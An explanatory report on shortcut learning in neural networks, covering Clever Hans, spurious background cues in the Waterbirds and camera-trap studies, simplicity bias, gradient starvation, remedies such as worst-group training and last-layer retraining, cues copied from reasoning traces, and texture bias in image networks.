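# Heuristics in neural networks: why learned shortcuts work most of the time and fail in systematic ways

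## What a learned shortcut is and why training rewards it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples, without anyone writing down the rule it follows. The resulting rule is often a heuristic, a simple rule that usually gives the right answer with little effort but isn't guaranteed to. People use heuristics too, and psychologists have long argued over how good they are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented the errors heuristics cause, while Gerd Gigerenzer documented their successes. In neural networks, the troublesome heuristics are shortcuts, which work on data like the training data but fail systematically when conditions change.

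### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for four years, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He added, worked with fractions, gave the day of the week for a date and spelled words using a code of taps. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans gave some strangers correct answers while von Osten was away. In September, thirteen observers, including a circus manager and the zoo's director, watched for signals, found none and signed a statement ruling out tricks.

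The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse through October and November. *Clever Hans* (1911), first published in German in 1907, reports his results. Pfungst mainly varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner could see the number card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see it, he was right in 8% of 49 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum knowing the total, he got 29 of 31.

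When Hans wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the cues Hans was using. After posing a problem, a questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unknowingly jerked their head up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

Pfungst could then run the horse at will. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Hans read the signal reliably up to about three and a half metres and never beyond four and a half. (Von Osten helped with most of the distance trials, believing that they measured the horse's hearing.)

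Pfungst had to reconstruct how Hans came to do this, but his account is persuasive. The pins, balls and spoken words varied from lesson to lesson. The only constant was that von Osten straightened up at the last correct tap, and Hans got a carrot only if he stopped there. Von Osten meant to reward counting, but he rewarded any method of stopping at the right tap, and Hans could do that just by watching him.

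### Cues, core features and spurious correlations

The same thing happens in image recognition. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the tags that a commercial service gave to three photographs of cows. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". It tagged a cow on a beach with "water", "beach" and "seashore", and "cow" was not among its top five tags. A third picture, also by the water, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs prove little, but they make the terms easy to define.

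When a network learns to recognize cows in photographs, the core feature is the animal's own form, the property that makes the answer right. The cue is the property that a shortcut responds to, such as the grass. Grass and cows appear together in most photographs, but this is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not in general. An input is typical if the cue and the core feature point to the same answer, as with a cow on grass, and atypical if they point to different answers, as with an empty meadow or a cow on a beach.

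Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. The lake behind a bird is irrelevant when the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but it becomes the core feature, and the bird a distraction, when the task is to sort the same pictures by habitat. The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people collect data, as when one photographer who signs every picture happens to have supplied all the waterbirds. Adding more data of the same kind does not remove either type of correlation.

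### What training rewards

A network receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Layer after layer, it multiplies and adds these numbers using adjustable numbers called weights, and it ends with a probability for each possible label. The weights usually start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

In each round of training, the program runs a handful of examples with known answers through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers were. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. This loss is 0.01 when the probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. After many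 thousands of rounds, the average loss over the training examples is low.

The training loss depends only on the network's answer, not on how the network reached it. A photograph labelled "cow" has nothing to mark which pixels show the cow. Suppose that 95% of the cow pictures contain grass and 95% of the other pictures do not. A network that detected only grass would be right 95% of the time, and every weight change that pushed it towards detecting grass would have lowered the average loss. Learning to detect the animal's shape would also lower the loss, but gradient training tends to favour the simpler feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves for one small network that a simple spurious feature can suppress the true signal.

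### Why the usual test misses it

Developers usually check a network with a held-out test, scoring it on a random part of the labelled examples that they set aside before training. This catches a network that has only memorized its training examples. It is much less effective against shortcuts, because if cows usually appear on grass in the training images, they usually do in the test images too.

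Suppose one rule classifies images by the grass and another by the animal, and both give the same answers on all typical inputs. Their test scores can differ only because of atypical inputs. If those make up 5% of the test, the scores can differ by at most five percentage points, and if the test contains none, the scores are identical. A larger test set drawn the same way only measures the same average more precisely.

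The average itself hides the problem. It is a weighted sum over groups of inputs:

average error = sum over groups of (share of the group × error in the group)

Suppose a model that relies on a shortcut errs on 1% of typical inputs and 60% of atypical ones. On a test where 95% of inputs are typical, its average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%. A second model that had learned the animal's shape, and erred on 4% of both groups, would do slightly worse on this test. If half the inputs were atypical, the second model's error would still be 4%, but the first model's would rise to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%, even with the same weights.

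Those figures are invented, but experiments yield similar ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. They then fine-tuned a standard image network, already trained on other images, on this set. Its accuracy on new pictures averaged 97.3%, with each of the four groups (combinations of bird and background) weighted by its share of the training set, but was 60.0% on the worst group. A network that classified hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond men were rare, averaged 94.8% and scored 41.1% on its worst group.

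Sagawa and colleagues could see this only because they knew the background of every picture and scored each group separately. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can expose a shortcut this way if it contains atypical inputs and somebody has thought of the right cue. A single overall score doesn't show how performance differs between groups or what caused it. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* recounts that pigeons learned to classify breast cancer images with 85% accuracy individually and 99% as a flock of four, but these scores don't show which cues the birds used.

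Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Inputs can leave the training distribution when the mix of typical and atypical cases changes, or when they come from a new place. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of a new place with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal 19.06% of the time in pictures taken at those sites on other days, and 41.04% of the time in pictures from nine new sites. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap.

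The backgrounds are a likely cause of the extra errors at new sites, but the experiment does not show that they are the only one. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal removed most of the scenery and lowered the error rate to 8.14% at the old sites and 19.56% at the new ones, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double. Camera type, lighting and viewing angle also differ between sites.

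### Levels of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by where the shapes were.

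Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested levels, according to how widely each rule works. The outermost level contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, then those that also work on test data from the same source, and at the centre the intended solution. Their toy task provides an example for every level but one. The example for that level, a rule that recalls stored pictures, is this report's addition.

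| Rule for stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Shapes moved or resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Recall the stored training pictures | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position, or by the number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Position and pixel count are both shortcuts for telling the stars from the moons. Exposing them takes separate tests. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel-count rule fails when they are resized, because the moons in the training pictures were smaller than the stars. Nothing in those pictures favours shape over either shortcut, and the network had no access to the intentions of the people who wanted it to use shape.

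Three rules fitted the training data equally well, and the network settled on position because of its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit just as well. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so each pixel position had its own weights and location was easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image. They trace inductive bias to four components: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The common loss described above contributes because it tends to stop a network from learning more once it has found a simple predictor.

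Researchers still disagree about the exact definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no unified definition and lists several competing ones. Some are based on accuracy on same-source data, some on whether the link between feature and label is causal, and some on how easily small changes to the input disrupt the feature.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) attempts a more formal definition by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must provide information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it must provide no such information. Formally, the spurious part and the answer are conditionally independent given the core part in deployment, but not in training.

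This definition excludes the simplest version of the cow example. If the animal's form fully determines the label, grass adds no information even in training, so it would not count as a spurious feature. Yet *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this situation, a perfectly informative core feature beside an imperfect cue, as one of the most canonical. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is looser and covers both cases. It counts any correlation between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the task as spurious, however strong it is, and says a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on one. This separates the data from the model, since a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given network never relies on.

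### Random error, memorising and lack of ability

Unlike random errors, which are scattered unpredictably across inputs, shortcut errors cluster on certain kinds of input. In the worked example, the atypical 5% of inputs account for 3.00 of the 3.95 percentage points of error, or about three quarters of the mistakes. Anyone who knows the cue can also produce the mistakes on demand, as Pfungst did when he made Hans tap 14.

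Memorising is easy to confuse with using a shortcut, since a network can reach a low training loss either way. A network that has only memorised its training pictures fails on new pictures from the same source, while one that uses a shortcut succeeds on them. A network can also do both. The bird network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of new pictures in its worst group. It probably used the background for most training pictures and memorised the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a particular risk for networks with very many weights. A few counterexamples in the training set therefore don't guarantee that a network will learn the core feature.

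The same bird pictures offer a fairly direct test of whether the network uses the shortcut because it lacks the ability to do better. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network in two ways, stopping early both times so that it could not memorize the exceptions. Ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, gave 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Training that lowered the loss of whichever group was doing worst gave 93.2% and 86.0%. So the network could learn to tell the birds apart on unusual backgrounds, but ordinary training did little to reward it for doing so.

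The remedy required the researchers to label the background of every training picture. It also depended on regularizing the network. When the network was trained to the end with default settings, the new objective did not improve accuracy on the worst group of celebrity portraits, which stayed at 41.1%.

Networks that rely on shortcuts still generalise to new inputs. Some label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, though their training data contained nothing like it and most people would see no guitar in it. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction".

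## Experiments with planted cues: why networks choose the easier feature

The network that sorted stars from moons could have used size or shape, but it used position. To find out why a network uses one feature rather than another, researchers build datasets in which they plant the cue themselves. They then know which property is the core feature, how often the cue agrees with it and what an ideal classifier would do with both.

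### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A meadow that fills a photograph is probably more available than a small cow in it, even if both predict the label equally well.

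The basic experiment uses lists of numbers instead of pictures. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the cue. The label shifts both values up or down, and random noise is added so that the sign of each value matches the label with a chosen probability. This probability is always 90% for the core feature and ranges from just above 50% to 90% for the cue. A program then multiplies each hidden value by an amplification factor and by its own random direction, which is a list of 100 numbers, and adds the two resulting lists to form the input. Amplifying the cue by a factor of 64 makes it a far larger part of the input but adds no information about the label.

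An ideal classifier undoes the amplification, so its answers don't depend on it. It does use the cue to some extent, because the cue carries real information. If the cue is right 85% of the time, the standard formula for data of this kind gives the core value about two and a half times the weight of the cue. Using the cue is therefore not a fault in itself, and Hermann and colleagues count only the excess:

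shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

To measure how much the classifier relies on the cue rather than the core feature, the researchers feed it 900 probe inputs that cover every combination of the two hidden values evenly, including many in which the cue and the core feature disagree. They compute how closely the classifier's answers follow the sign of the cue, then subtract how closely those answers follow the sign of the core feature. A classifier that uses only the cue scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

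An eight-layer network preferred the more available of two equally predictive features. With enough amplification of that feature, the network preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one such case, the bias toward it was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to +1. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data.

Besides amplifying a feature, Hermann and colleagues changed its availability by passing it through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so that a network would have to undo those layers to recover it. Networks preferred the feature that had passed through fewer layers. Size had a similar effect in pictures. Each picture held a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape encoded one of the hidden values. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image network favoured the circle even where its colour was less predictive.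 Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, which may partly explain why networks use backgrounds so readily.

### Why one nonlinear layer is enough

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A stack of linear layers is still a linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Most networks put a nonlinear step between the layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models, but adding a single hidden layer with a ReLU or a similar nonlinear step was enough to produce the bias.

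Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation for very wide networks. Training such a network barely changes any individual weight, and the trained network behaves like a simpler method that uses a fixed similarity formula to compare new inputs with the training examples. The architecture determines this formula, so researchers can work out which patterns of response the network can learn from given data.

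The linear network has only one such pattern for the data above, so amplifying a feature changes the overall strength of the response but not its shape. The ReLU network has two patterns, one straight and one curved, and amplifying a feature changes how much of each the network uses. The shape of its learned rule therefore depends on availability, which is unrelated to the labels.

According to the resulting theorem, the ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance by which the label shifts its value. Since μ grows with predictivity, the network is always more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a cue that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so by this formula the network is more sensitive to the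 cue once the cue's amplification exceeds the core feature's by about a quarter.

The proof covers two-layer networks, assumes very little noise and replaces the exact similarity formula with a quadratic approximation. It also uses a different measure of sensitivity from the experiments. It shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had earlier found a more extreme preference. They define a feature as simpler when it takes fewer straight cuts to separate the classes using that feature alone. One cut is enough if every positive example has a high value and every negative example a low one, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

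Researchers gave networks one single-cut feature and many five-band features, each of which was enough on its own for perfect accuracy. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect on their predictions. In one test, a network used only the single-cut feature even though 249 banded ones were available. The networks were able to learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the single-cut feature.

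Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures, using images that each had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class made no difference, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

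This preference can lower accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature, made noisy so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, with seven-band features that allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. An extensive search over training settings did not help. The networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple feature without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

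Simplicity in this sense is only one source of availability. In the amplification experiments of Hermann and colleagues, each feature needed only a single cut, so the two were equally simple by Shah's measure, but the networks still relied more on the amplified one.

### Gradient starvation

Neither result explains why a network stops at the easy feature when it could go on to learn the core feature as well. One explanation is the loss described in the previous section. In each round of training, the gradient (the direction and size of the weight changes) is a sum of contributions from the examples. With the logistic loss, the two-class version of that loss, an example's contribution is proportional to the probability the network still gives the wrong label, so examples it already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing.

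Suppose the core feature points to the right label in all 100 training examples, while the cue points to the right label in 95 and the wrong one in 5. The cue is so much more available that the network learns it long before the core feature has any noticeable effect. The figures below are invented for illustration. The "push" is the sum of the examples' contributions towards learning the core feature.

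| Stage of training | Probability of right label, 95 typical examples | Probability of right label, 5 atypical examples | Average loss | Push towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 95 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.50 = 50 |
| Cue learned | 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Exceptions memorised | 99.75% | 95% | 0.005 | 95 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 |

At the start, every example pushes the network towards the core feature. By the time the network has learned the cue, that total push has fallen by four fifths, because the network's outputs on the 95 typical examples are already nearly right. Half of the remaining push comes from the five exceptions. The exceptions also stop the network from relying more on the cue, because their push against it now exactly balances the typical examples' push towards it.

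A large network can also memorise five exceptions by linking the correct label to some accidental detail of each one. The exceptions then no longer counteract the cue, the network's confidence in the typical examples rises further, and the training signal for the core feature falls to about 1% of its starting value. The signal never reaches zero, so the network may still learn the core feature slowly, but the average loss is already close to its minimum.

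Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and described how common features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect more generally as occurring when strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. They proved that this happens in a very wide network trained with logistic loss when two features differ in strength and the training examples mix them.

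In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other architectures and the usual methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

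One test with handwritten digits used colour as the cue. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label for 80% of the digits in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. The same kind of network scored 73.0% when it learned from grey digits.

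This result is ambiguous because colour was the better guide in training, at about 85% against 75%, so even an ideal classifier would have relied on it heavily. Hermann and colleagues make the same criticism of the theory, because its notion of a feature's strength combines how predictive the feature is with how available it is.

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, supports their account of the mechanism more directly. It adds a penalty for large output scores, so the network cannot become extremely confident and the typical examples keep contributing to the gradient. Accuracy on the coloured test digits rose to 68.4%. The network had not stopped using colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, it did exactly as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4%. But it was less confident about colour, and when the digit was present its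 shape could outweigh the colour. (The researchers chose the size of the penalty with access to the test data, so 68.4% is an optimistic figure.)

Gradient starvation cannot be the only cause of shortcut bias, because Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in networks trained with a different loss, squared error. Gradient starvation is not always harmful, either. If new data resemble the training data, the strongest features still predict well, and ignoring the weaker ones can reduce overfitting.

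### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset, a set of composite bird pictures made by Sagawa and colleagues, has become a standard test of these ideas. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest, and the water backgrounds are ocean or lake. As the previous section reported, a network trained in the ordinary way does well on average but makes many errors on its worst group.

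Hermann and colleagues used these pictures to test whether predictivity alone explains the errors. In their version, the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, so an ideal classifier would have relied little on the background. Yet the networks' accuracy on mismatched pictures fell sharply as the background became more predictive. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or taking out the colour. Each change raised accuracy on mismatched pictures, as expected if availability was part of the cause.

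Sagawa and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, tested a remedy called worst-group training (formally, group distributionally robust optimization), which gives each combination of bird and background a weight. When a group's loss is high, its weight rises and its examples count for more in the next round. With settings tuned for both methods, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7% under ordinary training to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network all four groups equally often gave 88.0% on the worst group.

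Gradient starvation helps to explain why the method needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. The method can change what a network learns only while the loss on the exceptions is still high. Once the network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, their loss is almost zero, and there is no longer a worst group for the method to act on.

### A core feature learned but underweighted

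In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the background with plain grey to test whether the low worst-group scores meant that the network had never learned what waterbirds look like. They trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds, which differed in how often the background matched the bird.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
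|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. But it recognised birds on grey about as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the network had information about both, but the background often outweighed the bird.

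That suggests a cheap repair. The last layer of such a network takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and adds them up with a weight for each. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers as they were, threw away the last layer and trained a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. (The starting figure for Waterbirds differs from Sagawa's because the two teams trained and tuned their networks differently.)

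These image networks had already trained on a large collection of other photographs, which may be where they learned about birds. But the researchers found much the same with networks trained from scratch on stacked pictures like Shah's. The top half held a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which was the core feature, held a harder digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks got every picture wrong in their worst group. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it was a digit or clothing.

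A new last layer could not recover the core feature for cars and trucks, where that feature was much harder to learn than the cue and the training data contained no exceptions. When the researchers made the cue and the core feature disagree in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a new last layer recovered the core feature for vehicles too. Shah's result therefore holds under harsh conditions, and his test measured only which feature determined the answer, not what the earlier layers had computed. In milder conditions, networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight.

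### What each remedy needs to know

Most of these methods require someone to have identified the cue. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on hair colour, and shows which data it needs group labels for. "Waterbird on land" is one such label. A validation set consists of labelled examples that developers hold back from training and use to choose settings. Just Train Twice tries to detect the rare groups in the training data without group labels. The figure for spectral decoupling comes from Pezeshki and colleagues, and the others come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

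| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | None |
| Spectral decoupling | Not reported | 83.2% | None during training |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | Validation set, to choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | Validation set, to choose settings and train the last layer |
| Worst-group training | 91.4% | 88.9% | Training set and validation set |

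Last-layer retraining does about as well as worst-group training and needs far fewer labels. It works better when it uses examples the network has not trained on, perhaps because a network's features for its own training examples partly reflect memorisation. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that needs even fewer labels. It holds back a random part of the training data and gives more weight to the held-back examples with a high loss.

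The labels don't have to be exact. In one experiment with the portraits, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the true spurious attribute, sex, and gave the method labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. The inexact labels helped a lot here, though lipstick is a close stand-in for sex in pictures of celebrities.

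### Cues planted in reasoning traces

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The text of those steps, the trace, can contain cues. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted some in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small language models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, keeping the last digit leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

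One model read the whole trace at every step. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each sub-calculation and passed back only the result. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. When the traces were 25% to 50% longer than any in training, the first model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. The researchers could not tell from the errors alone what the first model had learned, so they built six tasks in which they knew the shortcut in advance.

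In one of these experiments, the model had to compute a value z, square it twice and add another number, using modular arithmetic. In training, the researchers always chose the added number so that the answer equaled z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which reduces to 1, and the added number is 2, so the answer is 3. The model could get this answer by doing the arithmetic or by copying z from earlier in the trace. In the test, the added number was arbitrary. If it is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

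The model that read the whole trace was right on 100% of new expressions built like the training ones but on 7.0% of those that broke the link, where 92.7% of its answers were the copied digit. The recursive model had no access to z when it computed the answer, and it was right 87.3% of the time. Across all six tasks, the full-trace model was right 0.3% to 14.7% of the time after the link broke, and 69.7% to 99.3% of its answers matched the planted cue. The recursive model was right 86.0% to 99.7% of the time.

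When the answer can be any of ten digits, a wrong answer that matches the cue is strong evidence that the network used the cue, since random errors would match it only about a tenth of the time. The evidence is weaker in the true-or-false task where the test reverses the link between cue and answer, because every wrong answer then has to match the cue. In two of the tasks, at least 15% of the answers matched neither the cue nor the correct result, so the planted shortcut does not explain every error.

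The full-trace model had the capacity for the right rule, since Yang and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more machinery. They argue that it learned to copy instead because copying is a shorter rule that fits the same training data. The recursive model could learn the same shortcut in trial versions of the copying task where the final step contained a disguised but recoverable form of z. It avoided the shortcut in the six tasks because it had no access to the cue.

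### Limits of artificial data

Researchers use stacked digits and pasted birds partly because nobody has a general definition of a feature, and it is easier to say what the features are in partly synthetic images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) give this explanation for the use of such images in earlier work on simplicity bias. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. An ordinary photograph does not come divided into the animal, its shadow and the grass it has flattened. Researchers do not know how well each one predicts the label, and they have no ideal classifier to compare a network with.

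Planted cues also tend to be extreme. An amplification of 64 or a cue that never fails makes an effect easy to detect but gives little evidence of how often such conditions arise in practice. Shah and colleagues present the wider relevance of their findings as a conjecture. The models of Yang and colleagues had about 10 million adjustable weights and trained only on symbolic arithmetic, so their results show that training can produce models that copy from their own traces, but not how often large commercial models do so.

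Photographs with edited backgrounds come closer to ordinary conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer, for nine broad classes of object, to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background and 86% on a background from another, randomly chosen picture, so the misleading background lowered its accuracy by only about six percentage points. These scores are averages over all pictures and are not directly comparable with the worst-group scores on Waterbirds.

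## Recognising objects by texture, parts or outline

Kirichenko's ImageNet network coped fairly well with misleading backgrounds, so most of the cues it used must have been in the objects themselves. In an ordinary photograph, a cat's fur, its ears and tail, and its outline all go with the label "cat". Researchers have argued since 2018 about which of these cues image networks use.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

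In the mid-2010s the usual view was that networks recognised objects by shape. Early layers detected edges, later layers combined the edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers recognised the car. Some findings did not fit. Networks could still classify pictures that researchers had scrambled into pure texture, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put the two views to a test with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

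They made the pictures by style transfer. The program runs two images, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, through a trained network. It records where each of the network's feature detectors responds to the cat, but only which detectors tend to respond together to the skin, regardless of where. It then adjusts the pixels of a third image until the detectors respond in the same places as they did for the cat and in the same combinations as they did for the skin. The result looks like a cat covered in grey wrinkles.

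ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. Its top three labels for the hybrid were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%). All other labels, including those for cats, shared the remaining 0.1% or so.

The full experiment used 1,280 hybrids from 16 categories, including bears, bottles and trucks. All four networks tested had correctly classified the object and texture pictures used to make the hybrids. People saw each hybrid for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. This experiment and eight related ones involved a total of 97 people and 48,560 trials.

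Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Of the answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A substantial number of other answers matched neither cue, because many of the hybrids were hard for both people and networks.

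The researchers had also tried simpler tests. Removing the colour from ordinary pictures made little difference to how well people or networks did. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings. But the networks had trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture. The hybrids were meant to avoid this problem, since they look more like natural images.

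### Training on restyled pictures

To test whether the preference for texture came from the networks' design or their training data, Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet. They gave each photograph the brushwork and colours of a randomly chosen painting, so that its surface appearance no longer indicated the label but most of its shape survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training data.

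Another test shows why training on ordinary photographs does so little to make a network learn whole shapes. BagNets are modified ResNets that process small patches of a picture and cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

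| Network | Ordinary photographs | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, patches 17 pixels wide | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, patches 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% |

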